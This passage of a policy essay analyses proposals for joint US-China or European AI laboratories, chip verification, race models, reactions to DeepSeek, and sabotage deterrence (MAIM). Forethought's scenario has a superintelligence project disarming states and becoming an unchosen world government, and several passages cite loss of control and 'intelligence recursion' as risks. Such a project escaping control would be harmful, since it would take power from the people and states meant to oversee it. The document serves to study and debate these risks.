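Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, each country would have its own version of the world's best model. A country that cheated could train its version further in a hidden data centre, so the joint laboratory would give it a head start. The laboratory would stay ahead only if it could improve the model faster than that country could.

The main reply is that data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and tracking new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside a monitored building; that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. They would need constant physical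 access at first, but might later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. They would also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation is doubtful because companies already train their most capable models for paying customers.

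Better methods could also defeat a system based on counting chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a secret project would need only 1/243 as much after five years, so they also want to restrict some AI research. Acheson's advisers similarly relied on uranium being scarce when they proposed international ownership of the mines, but by the 1950s it had turned out to be far more common than they had thought.

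A joint laboratory would need further checks. Each government would want proof that it was getting its share of the computing power and that the other side's engineers had not hidden a flaw in its version of the model. Both would therefore have to see the training data and the code. They would also have to let inspectors into data centres that might be used for military work, a demand similar to one Stalin refused in 1946.

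### Could a member seize the laboratory?

Acheson's advisers thought a country might one day seize the international plants on its territory. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain too much by seizing those within its borders. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a seizure as a clear signal of warlike intent, so an atomic attack would at least not come as a surprise.

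AI models are easier to steal unnoticed because a spy could copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without removing the original. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate MAGIC from the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and threaten leakers with prison. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both rivals. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, proposes his own "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* and would build secure chips and data centres before pooling any work on more capable models. He also worries that someone inside the project could take it over.

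MacAskill's safeguards are aimed at the United States, where half of his project's data centres would be. Every founder's leader would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures might deter a seizure, but a kill switch cannot destroy a copy of the weights that someone has already taken elsewhere.

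The same system would work badly with only two members, because if both had to agree before anyone could use the model, either could switch it off for both during a crisis. Goldstein and Salib's proposal largely avoids this problem by giving each country its own version of the model, which also leaves little reason to steal it. There would still be reason to seize the chips, unless each country already housed its half of them.

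### Would it spread military skill?

In 1946 the American advisers estimated that revealing some of their country's knowledge early might save a capable nation as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb. They thought this was worth the risk. But France, India and Pakistan later received peaceful nuclear assistance under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and went on to build nuclear weapons.

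Goldstein and Salib accept that skills would spread between the two rivals. In their view, leaks are a nuisance between competing companies but useful between the United States and China, because they keep the two countries level. This reasoning is reasonable if the main danger is that one country panics about falling behind. It is less convincing if American superiority helps deter China from attacking Taiwan. In that case, a joint laboratory could reduce the risk of a preventive attack while raising the risk of a war over Taiwan.

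Hausenloy and colleagues would check all research before sharing it, even with members. Brundage suggests testing whether separate teams could each know only part of the methods, so that a defector could not take everything. But such secrecy makes the laboratory less reassuring, because a Chinese scientist who sees only a tenth of the project cannot tell Beijing that the rest is harmless.

### Could the project itself become too powerful?

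Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI improved it to superintelligence very quickly. Whoever ran the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines and disarm every other state. They would then be, in effect, a world government that nobody had chosen.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop, especially if it controlled the whole chip supply chain. If it included both the United States and China, no other country would be strong enough to resist it. Russia, India or Europe might fear the two together more than they now fear either one.

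Forethought still prefers a project run by several governments to one run by a single government, since each could resist if another turned authoritarian. It recommends temporary rules that members would have to renegotiate after a set period, and fixed voting shares so that no country could gain control through population growth. It also recommends giving non-member countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. These measures all depend on members obeying the rules even after they have the power to ignore them.

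This objection applies less to Goldstein and Salib's laboratory, because two rival governments would each control a version of the model. But this arrangement would also make secret projects easier. A strict monopoly like MAGIC would leave fewer places to cheat but put far more power in one institution.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither government appears to have endorsed a joint frontier laboratory. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. At the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman judged that the recommendation had not yet changed policy much, and that most American officials wanted a general technological lead. The aim of "global dominance" in the 2025 AI Action Plan is also hard to reconcile with an equal partnership.

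Current American export controls would also be an obstacle. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, while Goldstein and Salib's plan would require it to give China a large share of American computing power. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would need exceptions from these controls, because American law treats sharing some controlled technology with a foreign national as an export.

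China talks more warmly about cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its home. But a joint laboratory would be very different from a body for discussing rules and sharing technology with poorer countries, because China would have to train its best models together with Americans and admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

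The United States and China work together on some expensive science, such as ITER, the fusion experiment in France. Scher and colleagues found that neither country was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They suggest starting with small steps to build confidence, such as exchanging information, and adding binding limits only as political support grows.

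## Would Washington and Beijing speed up in response?

A bloc facility such as EFAI can set off an arms race only if the United States or China reacts to it. Realists who fear a third laboratory expect such a reaction, but a government that already has many reasons to hurry may not speed up further. Formal models of technology races show when a new competitor gives the others a reason to cut corners. Whether EFAI would count as a competitor depends on its size and its ideas. The best recent evidence of how governments respond to AI developed elsewhere comes from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised nearly everyone.

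### A race in which teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety effort between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety effort is also the chance that its AI works as intended. A team that wins with an effort of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

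*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the second-place team has nothing to lose, so it will drop all precautions if that might let it win. The leader's safety effort is then limited to the size of its lead. If its capability is 0.8 and the next team's is 0.5, it can make a safety effort of 0.3 and still match a rival that makes none. At lower enmity the second team is less reckless, and the leader's safety effort is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead allows an effort of 0.6.

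Now suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, *n* such numbers split the range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the leader is ahead of the next team by 1/(*n* + 1). That is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three. At enmity 1, the average chance of disaster is one minus the lead, so a third team raises it from 67% to 75%. The same model gives these results at lower enmity:

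| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two teams** | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| **Three teams** | 75% | 67% | 53% |

A third laboratory that reduced enmity among all the teams by a quarter would therefore cancel out the danger it added. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, but EFAI would have that effect only if its members would otherwise have entered the race separately.

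These percentages are about accidents, not war, because the model does not include attacks, threats or blockades. A race with fewer precautions could make war more likely, but the model does not estimate how often that would happen. The percentages also depend on an assumed range of capabilities, so they are not forecasts.

In this calculation, the third team is as likely to lead as the other two, whereas EFAI is less likely to lead than the United States or China. When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between first and second place matters. If we use shares of computing power as a rough measure of capability, the United States has 0.75, China 0.15 and the EU 0.05. The American lead over China is therefore 0.6, and a European laboratory would not change the gap between first and second place unless it overtook China's best laboratory.

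An extra team can even make a race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Weak teams then take the risks, but a weak team is unlikely to win against several others. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 6, with enmity at 1, adding a third team would lower the risk from about 3.7% to 3.1%.

### When being close is dangerous

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states. It calls a race *decisive* if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In its formula, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. States usually take more risks in more decisive races, because cutting corners is more likely to win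 them the race.

Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. When states can see each other's progress, both relax if they are far apart and cut corners if they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races.

The space race has been used as an example of what happens when two states can see that their race is close. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Secrecy worsened the missile race of the same years. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, hoping that Washington would give up, but American officials believed the United States was behind and built faster.

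An open European laboratory would be in a safer position than either, because everyone could see that it was far behind. Its research into new methods should also cause little alarm at first. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. American spending rose sharply once the estimates narrowed and success looked likely. By this reasoning, EFAI would become provocative when one of its ideas clearly worked.

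The response also depends on who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. Washington should therefore worry less about a European lead than a Chinese one. Beijing has less reason to distinguish between a European lead and an American one.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied how a lagging state behaves while both sides are still learning to make a technology safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up increases the danger. But a capable state that lags behind a bitter enemy may risk using an unsafe system, and letting it catch up reduces the danger.

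The United States and China probably fit the second description better. If so, EFAI might reduce the risk of accidents by publishing methods that help China catch up, though American officials would object to that help. I would not put much weight on this result, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that close races can be the most dangerous.

### Whether a small laboratory can end restraint

Governments also decide whether to race at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates,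 both suffer a cost *c*, which represents misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. Few other models of this kind include war in the cost.

Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 30%, the left side is 20. If *c* is 10, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 30, they can hold back, but only if each expects the other to. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

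Even when the harm from a disaster, *c*, is very large, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. It will suffer that harm either way, so it may as well improve its chance of winning. With three players, a single reckless laboratory could lead the other two to abandon restraint. But this would hold only if the laboratory could plausibly build AGI, since otherwise it could not cause the disaster that makes restraint pointless.

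Abraham and colleagues left races with more than two countries for future work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also modeled two countries, on the grounds that computing power and talent are so concentrated. In their model, the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that smaller states may take part, but its main result would hold with more players.

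A laboratory just behind the leader could matter more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two companies, and the one behind always races. The leader may pause once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then wait until either safety research or its rival catches up. A close follower would therefore shorten the pause. EFAI would have this effect only if it came much closer to the frontier than its current plans suggest.

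### Is EFAI large enough to provoke anyone?

EFAI's planned computing time equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 chips. The largest AI data centres in late 2026 use close to a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly 500,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment.

| | GPU-hours |
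| --- | --- |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2.8 million in total |
| EFAI's planned allowance | 100 million a year |
| Colossus with its first 100,000 chips | 876 million a year |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | About 4.4 billion a year |

A new chip does several times as much work in an hour as one from 2020, so these figures are only a rough guide. They probably make EFAI look more powerful than it is, because public supercomputers often keep older chips in use. Leicht's estimate of 3 million chips for a real frontier laboratory is about 260 times EFAI's allowance.

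The gap in money is even wider. The largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, while EFAI has about €200 million a year plus its computing time. In China, Alibaba alone has announced more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. EFAI's first round of funding is about 2% of that amount.

Given these numbers, EFAI should have almost no effect on American and Chinese military plans. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells several million a year, which is about EFAI's whole allowance every day. Chinese military planners would learn little about how fast American AI is improving by counting EFAI's chips.

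EFAI's timetable does not suggest a sudden challenge either. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported an EU envoy's warning two days before the launch. But EFAI is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, when five to fourteen months of that 12-18 month period will be left.

The main reply is that a new method could matter more than size. The Élysée says EFAI will look beyond large language models, where a small group might find something the largest companies have missed. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They trained their largest version on eight GPUs for three and a half days, or about 670 GPU-hours. EFAI would have that much GPU time every four minutes, on better chips.

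More recently, DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3's final training run, not counting earlier experiments. EFAI's yearly allowance would cover about 35 such runs, so EFAI could train a strong model by the standards of late 2024. It could not match the frontier models of late 2026 with that allowance unless it found much more efficient methods.

The transformer also shows that competitors can benefit from an open discovery. Google published it, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. If EFAI published something equally important, American companies could use it with about fifteen times Europe's computing power, and Chinese companies with about three times. Both countries' military AI might then improve faster, but the cause would be copying Europe's discovery rather than fear of Europe.

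The argument that EFAI is too small to matter is therefore strong as long as the laboratory produces ordinary results, but much weaker if it makes a major discovery. Such a discovery is unlikely in any given year, but it is the reason for building the laboratory.

### What governments did after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors doubted that AI needed so many chips. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik.

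Some companies did speed up. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and it released a new model, o3-mini, on 31 January. It is less clear that anyone spent more because of DeepSeek. On 3 January, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on AI data centres. The day after Trump ordered a new AI action plan, Meta announced plans to spend $60–65 billion. Both announcements and Trump's order came before the stock market fell.

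Governments responded mainly with restrictions. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. In April the Trump administration required licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Officials had been considering limits on the H20 before R1 came out, so the licence requirement may not have been a response to DeepSeek.

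But in July Washington allowed H20 sales again, and it later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. A government that believed DeepSeek had brought China close to a decisive advantage would probably not have let Nvidia sell it better chips.

Beijing treated DeepSeek as a success to build on. Xi Jinping invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders in February. In March the government announced a fund expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion, for AI and other technologies over 20 years. Reuters later reported that Chinese military organisations were looking for ways to use DeepSeek's models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on them.

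There is no clear public evidence that DeepSeek made the Pentagon speed up a particular weapon. It did make companies hurry, and it gave the Chinese armed forces a useful tool. A European laboratory that is not close to the frontier should provoke a weaker reaction in Washington than DeepSeek, which was close to it and came from America's main rival.

### The reasons the two governments give for speed

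American plans are mostly about China. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and closing gaps in chip controls. It treated allies mainly as customers and warned that they would turn to America's rivals if American companies did not meet their demand for AI. A good European alternative would threaten sales to those allies, so officials who followed the plan would have more reason to promote American exports than to build weapons faster.

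Trump has sometimes spoken of leading every country, not only China. In September 2026 he said, "We are leading China, and all others", according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. A president who wants to lead everyone could object to a European laboratory that caught up, but Trump was boasting about a lead that EFAI does not threaten.

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It said the major developed countries were treating AI as important to their competitiveness and security, so China was already taking Europe into account. More recent Chinese policy stresses economic growth and self-reliance. When Xi led a study session on AI for the Communist Party's top leaders in April 2025, he called for an independent supply of chips and software. That goal is much more a response to American export controls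 than to anything Europe has built.

Before EFAI existed, Washington and Beijing already had strong reasons to move quickly, and those reasons do not depend on what happens in Paris. However, public plans do not reveal everything about either government's military motives.

### How Washington has used chips as leverage over Europe

The United States can restrict the chips that a European laboratory uses, so it does not need to win an arms race against it. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip sales. The top group of 18 partners faced few limits. Most other countries could each buy at most the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, unless they obtained special permission.

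The rule put EU countries in different groups. Of the seven countries that later founded EFAI, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in the top group, while Luxembourg and Poland were not. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

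Chips came up again in that summer's trade deal. In a joint statement in August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with Washington's, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". A few days later, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and limits on chip exports on countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. He did not name the EU, but it has some of the strictest such rules.

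Washington could use the same threat against EFAI, although these earlier disputes were about taxes, trade and leaks to China rather than a shared laboratory. An export ban would not remove the chips already in European supercomputers, but over five years the laboratory will need newer ones. Switching to Chinese chips would be difficult because the US Commerce Department warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules.

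Washington could also offer Europe a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which the state that is behind stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Washington could give chips and technical help to EFAI if the laboratory agreed not to build certain military capabilities. Beijing might then find the laboratory less dangerous, or it might see the deal as proof that the laboratory answered to Washington.

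Either approach would cost the United States much less than a faster military programme. A quarrel over chips could damage the alliance, but it would not by itself bring the United States and China closer to war.

### Official reactions to European projects

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have responded publicly to EFAI in the three days after its launch. That is too short a time to mean much. Diplomats may have raised concerns in private, and intelligence agencies would not announce it if they had started monitoring EFAI.

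Europe's existing AI companies offer weak evidence of how Washington and Beijing would respond. Since 2023, the French developer Mistral has released capable models that anyone can download. Neither great power is known to have named Mistral as a reason to speed up its military AI. But Mistral is a private company, while seven governments and the European Commission back EFAI.

Washington reacted more strongly to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers, objecting that its signals could interfere with military uses of GPS. If an enemy used Galileo in a war, the United States might be unable to jam it without also jamming its own forces' GPS. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when the EU agreed to change one of Galileo's signals.

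China first responded to Galileo by joining it. In 2003 it agreed to contribute €200 million, but Europeans later kept it out of sensitive parts of the project. China then expanded its own system, BeiDou, into a global one. It might have done this anyway, since it had launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, but losing influence over Galileo gave it another reason.

Galileo's history suggests that Washington will look for specific military problems and bargain over them, and that inviting China in and then shutting it out could be worse than never inviting it. The comparison is limited because a navigation signal has an obvious use in guiding missiles, while EFAI has not built anything yet.

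### Why a reaction would be hard to recognise

Suppose China's spending on military AI has been growing by 20% a year, and it grows by 26% in the year after EFAI opens. The extra six points might be a response to EFAI, but they might also come from a new American weapon, tension over Taiwan or cheaper chips. Much of the spending is secret, so outsiders may not even know the earlier growth rate.

Budget timetables make the dates misleading. The White House is due to send Congress its budget in February 2027, before EFAI opens, for the fiscal year starting that October. The first regular budget in which Washington could respond to the laboratory's results would start in October 2028. China approved its current five-year plan in March 2026, nine months before EFAI's launch, but it can change its annual budgets before the next plan.

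OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had been preparing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres, for months when R1 was released. Their heads announced it beside Trump on 21 January 2025, one day after the release, so it is easy to mistake for a response. But R1 had not yet caused much alarm.

Officials also have reasons to exaggerate the threat from EFAI. A general who has wanted a larger AI budget for years can present the laboratory as a new danger, and the budget might have grown without it. Officials' statements about the laboratory are therefore weaker evidence of a response than changes in government action that were not already planned.

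If China or the United States suddenly moved money into the kind of research EFAI was doing while its other military AI programmes continued as planned, that would be stronger evidence of a response to EFAI. Even then, the government might be copying a promising method rather than reacting to a threat. A government that was copying would probably be content to keep reading EFAI's papers, whereas one that felt threatened would be more likely to make its own work in the same area secret.

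Sputnik is easier to interpret because Eisenhower had given speed a low priority and reversed that decision after the Soviet launch. A comparable sign today would be Washington or Beijing citing EFAI's progress as its reason for abandoning a limit it had already accepted, such as Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

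## Would a rival sabotage or attack the laboratory?

A government that feared a shared laboratory could steal its work, corrupt its software or destroy its computers instead of trying to outspend it. This would be the most direct way for a research project to lead to great-power conflict, because the laboratory's owners or their allies might retaliate. Political scientists have long studied why states attack rivals that are growing stronger. Since 2025 several writers have applied this research to AI, but nearly always to American and Chinese projects, so applying it to EFAI is mostly inference.

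### Why a state might fight to stop its own decline

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that could foresee its result should both prefer a settlement close to that result to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives three reasons why they may fail to reach one. One side may hide its strength or bluff about it, the thing in dispute may be hard to divide, or the two sides may not trust each other to keep a bargain that both prefer to war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that disputes over things that are hard to divide are really failures of trust as well. It also shows that a large, rapid shift in power can make such failures end in war.

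Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war today with a probability of 0.6, but B is building something that will cut that to 0.3. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A gives 10% of the weight to the period before the shift and 90% to everything afterwards.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If A waits, B can offer it everything until the shift, which is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After the shift, B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will not leave A more than 0.4. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so A fights. B would do better to promise A a larger share later than to fight now, but A has no reason to think B would keep that promise once B was stronger. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, peace would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and A would accept.

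In this model, a shared facility matters if it changes how far a state expects its chances to fall. Suppose A is China, B is the United States, and Beijing expects American AI to cause the drop from 0.6 to 0.3. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| What Beijing expects | China's later chance of winning | Value of peace | Does China fight? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared facility | 0.3 | 0.46 | Yes |
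| A bloc facility that narrows the American lead | 0.4 | 0.55 | No |
| A bloc facility that adds to American strength | 0.2 | 0.37 | Yes |
| A joint facility that keeps the two level | 0.5 | 0.64 | No |
| A joint facility that Washington later seizes | 0.1 | 0.28 | Yes |

EFAI is probably too small to move China's chance by a tenth in either direction. If it raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.31, peace would be worth 0.47 to China, and it would still fight. A joint facility could do much more, but only if Beijing expected it to last. If Beijing thought there was more than about a 39% chance that Washington would seize it, fighting would again look better.

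These numbers make war look much too attractive for nuclear powers. If each side lost 0.3 by going to war, fighting now would be worth only 0.3 to China. Peace would be worth 0.37 even if China's later chance of winning fell to zero, because Washington would still give up something to avoid such a large loss. But if AI let the United States win later without any loss to itself, China could expect nothing after the shift, so peace would be worth only 0.1 and China would fight. A lot therefore depends on whether nuclear deterrence can survive advanced AI, as Fearon argued it can in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

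Leaders act on what they expect, even if they are wrong. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) sets out the variables that make such an attack more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the research in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), as showing that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He saw a dilemma in this, because explaining to policymakers how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it. European ministers who exaggerate what their laboratory will achieve could therefore make it slightly less safe.

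Powell also described how a state may attack even without a shift in power, because guarding against a threat forever costs more than trying to remove it once. If guarding against a rival's AI cost 3 units a year and the government discounted future costs at 5% a year, the total discounted cost would be 60. An attack with an expected cost of 50 would then appear to cost less.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

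States also have options that would harm them less than war. In the first example, suppose a cyberattack on the American project would impose a penalty of 0.05 on China and, if it worked, limit the fall in China's chance to 0.5. The cyberattack would be better for China than doing nothing if it had more than about a 28% chance of working, and better than war if that chance were above 50%.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by secretly degrading training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Since every state would know this, none would make the attempt. The three called this result "mutual assured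 AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Replying to critics of AI deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway, so they should agree on some rules for it. Governments could tell each other which projects would provoke them, respond in small steps first, and let inspectors into data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, and they think rivals would have months or years to interrupt one. They also think frontier AI is easy to disrupt at present, because it depends on fragile chip supplies and on enormous, hot data centres that are hard to put underground.

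### Why critics doubt that the threat would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that the threat of bombing gives a state little reason to stop its own AI programme, because a state that stops out of fear loses about as much as one whose programme is bombed.

One of the three, Michael Mazarr, later raised more objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. He also argues that each would watch the other so nervously that a mistake could start one. He thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike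 would fail, while MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis tested MAIM against the usual conditions for deterrence. The state making the threat needs a line that its rival cannot avoid crossing and that outsiders can see being crossed. AI that helps with research improves gradually, so no single day marks the start of a recursion. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis called this circular, because a state would already need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

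He also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis watched, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept building. A state that wanted to be certain of stopping its rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

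In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. For example, everyone can see an incoming missile and tell who fired it, but an AI system might imitate another country's hackers. They also point out that the victim can threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the American government suggested that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Beijing could not assume that an attack on a data centre would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might take that risk if it believed a limited attack could remove the American lead.

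Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM is closer to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme than to the threat of revenge its critics had taken it for. An attacker who only wants to stop a project does not need to punish anyone. That answers the point about identifying the attacker, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. They also argued that a vague red line can deter, since nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to start a war, and no rival has tried to find out.

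Better defences against sabotage could make matters worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) found that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that seeing a rival's work is harder than supporters of MAIM assume. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum view deterrence more favourably, but in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they warned that if projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, only the threat of missiles would remain.

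Oscar Delaney later put numbers on the argument in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

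The critics make a strong case that MAIM would not reliably stop a determined state, but they do not show that states will leave each other's AI projects alone. Spying and cyberattacks are cheap and easy to deny, and states already use both against each other, so sabotage could become common without deterring anyone.

### Does the logic cover a European laboratory?

Abecassis considered only the United States and China. Delaney writes that the same reasoning could apply to any two rivals, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion would gravely worry even allies, because they too would suffer if people lost control of it. So in principle, both Washington and Beijing could have a reason to stop EFAI.

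In practice EFAI does not threaten either great power enough to make an attack worthwhile. If China thought that EFAI would strengthen the United States and cut China's own later chance of winning from 0.31 to 0.30, stopping the laboratory would be worth only 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, to China. That is far less than the 0.05 it would lose by launching a cyberattack in the example. In Delaney's calculation, if the chance that China expected EFAI to leave it powerless were 5% instead of 70%, the final figure would be under 3% even if Europe were 90% likely to back down. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals have less reason to attack if they believe they can win the race themselves, and both great powers surely believe they can beat EFAI.

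The definition of a recursion might still cover a small laboratory. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing research without people. Assuming eight chips could run ten copies of a capable model, EFAI's 11,400 chips could run about 14,000 copies. Running that many would leave no chips for experiments, so research would be slow, but a nervous government might consider only the number of copies. Abecassis would rather set the threshold earlier, at the concentration of computing power. That threshold would be easier to check, but depending on where governments set it, EFAI could cross it on the day it opened.

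Russia may be a more likely attacker than China. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason to sabotage other countries' AI because it cannot compete, and it is already in a bitter conflict with most of EFAI's members over Ukraine. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used for deliveries to Ukraine, and Warsaw blamed Russian intelligence. NATO did not treat it as an act of war. It might respond similarly to sabotage at a computing centre, but if people died, the United States could face a crisis with Russia over a European laboratory.

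A joint facility would give the United States and China less reason to attack, since each would be damaging its own research. But Russia might fear a joint facility more than EFAI, because the two strongest powers would be sharing technology that Russia could not match.
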